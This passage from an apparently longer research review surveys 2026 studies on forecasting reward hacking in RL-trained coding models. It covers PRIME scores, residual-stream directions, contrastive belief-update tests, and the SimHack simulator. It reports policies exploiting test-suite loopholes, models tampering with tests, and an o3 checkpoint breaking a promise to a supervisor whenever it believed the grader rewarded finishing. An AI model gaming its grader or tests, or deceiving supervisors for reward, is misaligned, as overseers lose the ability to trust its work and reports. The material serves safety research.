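ARA reacts to exploits the policy is already producing. A policy might show signs earlier, if it learns what its grader fails to check before it starts exploiting those gaps. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, call this ability PRIME. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model with GRPO on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with known loopholes. A complete suite, not used in training, measured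 whether the code worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the same set of finished solutions and asked three questions about each:

1. Does this solution solve the task?
2. Would a limited test suite accept it?
3. Is there a mechanism by which it could pass the tests without solving the task?

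The policy didn't see any test results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks in the set for which the answers to all three questions get at least 4.

The onset of hacking was the first time at least 25 per cent of the policy's own solutions were hacks in two consecutive evaluations. On average this happened at step 164. The PRIME score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, at around step 124. The score also predicted how frequent hacking would become. The table gives the hack rate 20 steps after the score was measured, for 200 checkpoints from before the onset.

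| Hack rate now | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Policies that rarely hacked but had a high score were hacking more 20 steps later than policies that already hacked often but had a low score. The score forecasts later hacking much better than the current hack rate does. But checkpoints with high scores also tend to come later in training, and the table doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the training step. If most runs start hacking at around step 164, the step number alone might forecast the onset about as well. The 40-step lead also depends on the two thresholds, and Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive.

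The score is a less reliable guide to the severity of hacking when comparing different models. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended training with a higher score than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.82 against 0.78) but hacked less (48 per cent against 65). Beigi and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training limited its hacking.

The PRIME score seems to measure a policy's ability to hack, whether or not it is currently hacking. At step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the policy to the complete test suite. Hacking fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but the score stayed above 0.7. When they restored the faulty tests 80 steps later, hacking passed 25 per cent again within 22 steps. A high score is therefore a warning only if the reward still has a loophole. For other copies, they closed two of the three known loopholes, and the policy switched to the third.

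### The policy's activations

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the policy's residual stream. For each question, they took the difference between the mean activation before answers rated 4 or 5 and the mean activation before answers rated 0 or 1. The resulting directions predicted the ratings of new answers with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90. The activation signals appeared about five steps before the policy's answers improved.

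Those few steps would not have helped during the run, because the directions come from the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already widespread. The forecasts in the table use the policy's answers rather than these directions. Directions from one run might give early warning in the next, but Beigi and colleagues don't test this.

Projecting out all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than projecting out random directions did. Accuracy on ordinary coding problems hardly changed (0.61 to 0.59), while removing a direction for coding success reduced it to 0.44. The directions therefore affect hacking. But many of the hacks turned into ordinary failures, and the model also produced fewer of the partly correct solutions that pass the incomplete tests. Beigi and colleagues don't recommend the projection as a fix.

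EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to forecast exploits by estimating their probability while they were still too rare to observe. It started a model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words unprompted. The early estimates were too low by factors of hundreds to 100,000, but their trend perfectly separated the exploits that later emerged from those that didn't. The researchers point out that the test was easy, because they used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning and because most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits.

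A side result was that 62.5 per cent of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint came after reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, only 16.7 per cent did. The first hacks in a run may be accidents, which methods that look for deliberate hacking, such as monitors that read the reasoning for bad intentions, would miss.

### Models that side with their grader

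A policy may know what its grader rewards without acting on that knowledge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure whether models act on it, which they call reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. Their definition of a grader includes reward models, but their experiments use an automatic code grader.

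Researchers change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop (style A) and that users prefer another (style B). A second copy learns the reverse. The documents include users' preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. If the first copy uses style A in 80 per cent of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

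Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

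| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as when it believed the grader rewards finishing. The large gap therefore comes mainly from the other belief, which made the checkpoint far more honest. This is still worrying because the checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

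The gap also grew in models that had learned to hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to tamper with coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues propose watching for a sudden rise during training as an early warning of hacking, but they haven't tested this. It would take a lot of compute, since their full set of comparisons needs 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, and a model might show no gap because it hadn't adopted the new beliefs.

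### Simulating a run before paying for it

PRIME scores and belief tests both need checkpoints from the training run being studied. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict hacking before the run starts. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. Their main environment is a set of LeetCode programming problems with a loophole that lets the policy supply its own tests.

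SimHack doesn't simulate the language model. For each problem, it keeps only three probabilities, that a response is correct, a hack or something else, and estimates their starting values by sampling from the untrained policy. Each simulated training step has three parts:

1. Take the problems that come next in the planned order and draw the planned number of responses to each from its three probabilities.
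2. Calculate each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. GRPO uses the same quantity.
3. Update the probabilities for all the problems, including those not sampled. The simulator has learned from earlier runs how strongly a rewarded hack or correct solution on one problem affects every other problem.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to predict the results of eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model, and ran each set-up ten times to check. As a baseline, they used five of each set-up's real runs to predict the other five.

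| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of the onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across set-ups | 0.85 | 0.67 |

SimHack can beat the baseline of five real runs because the baseline's error is pure chance. It measures how much two groups of five identical runs differ. The median of all ten runs would be off by roughly half as much, or about 12 per cent, so SimHack did about as well as this test can show. One of the eight set-ups counts as a perfect prediction for both methods, apparently because its runs never reached the onset. Without that set-up, SimHack's error is 12.9 per cent. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs at predicting the 20th percentile, which matters more to a developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over.

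The ten small runs use about as much computing time as three full runs of the larger model, so the method saves time when a developer has many set-ups to compare.

### Why the starting hack rate isn't enough

The more often a policy already hacks, the sooner hacking should come to dominate its outputs. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) supports this in a simple case. (The company is unrelated to the PRIME score.) Its researchers secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8 per cent of stories at the start and reached half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6 per cent and took 18 steps, and "copper" started at 0.3 per cent and took 45. Even "Tuesday", which started at 0.16 per cent, had reached 48 per cent by step 100.

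In those runs, everything except the word stayed the same. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher starting hack rate could take longer to reach the onset, and that the same starting policy could reach it at very different times in different set-ups. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain this. In GRPO, the log-weight of a behaviour grows in each batch by

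κη·π·Ā

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage and κη is a constant of the training set-up. The starting hack rate supplies only π.

The advantage of a hack depends on how many other responses get full reward. If a share μ of the responses to a problem get full reward and the rest all get the same lower reward, each response with full reward has an advantage of √((1 − μ)/μ). Suppose 5 per cent of responses are hacks that get full reward. On a hard problem with no correct solutions, μ is 0.05 and a hack has an advantage of 4.4. On an easy problem that the policy solves correctly in another 70 per cent of responses, μ is 0.75 and a hack has an advantage of 0.6.

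This is probably why the order of the problems, or curriculum, matters. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Prime Intellect's researchers saw a similar effect with the hidden word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the policy had to pass every visible check to earn the task reward, which it almost never did, and after 77 steps when it earned partial credit on seven checks.

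The number of responses per problem matters because GRPO can't reinforce a hack that never appears. If 0.5 per cent of responses are hacks, a group of 16 contains at least one 8 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 does so 27 per cent of the time. Hacking began earlier with larger groups, although they also use more responses per step. The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the policy. The set-up that apparently never began hacking had a learning rate less than half that of the others, but a lower rate also makes the policy learn the real task more slowly.

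Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders from a collection they had designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders, and the policy solved slightly more problems without hacking before then. Some of the delay came from the designs themselves. Training on a few of the rejected orders would show how much choosing with the simulator added.

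The simulator also identifies the problems from which hacking is most likely to spread. In a second environment, the policy could pass by satisfying only the examples in the prompt. At first, faulty programs that happened to pass were fairly common and blatant hard-coding was rare. Hard-coding eventually dominated, so a forecast based on initial counts would have picked the wrong behaviour.

### From test suites to reward models

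Reinforcement updates are calculated the same way wherever the reward comes from, so the effects of frequency, advantage and learning rate should carry over to learned reward models. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its predictions with 318 training runs that targeted a range of behaviours. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which predicts that a feature's average moves with its covariance with the score. In a simulated policy, a trait that was not part of the reward function rose or fell as the equation predicts.

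Hacks are much harder to label with a reward model. SimHack and PRIME can count them because a complete test suite shows which programs fail. No such suite exists for helpfulness or tact, and even ARA uses outside measures of quality to check its good examples. A simulator of RLHF would also need a list of behaviours to track, such as flattery or padding, and its forecast would cover only those.

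Methods that look for knowledge of the grader may transfer worst, because a policy can exploit a reward model without representing it. Hahm and colleagues trained a policy that came to mention "AI" in every answer because its good answers already did. Asking that policy what its grader would accept might have revealed nothing.
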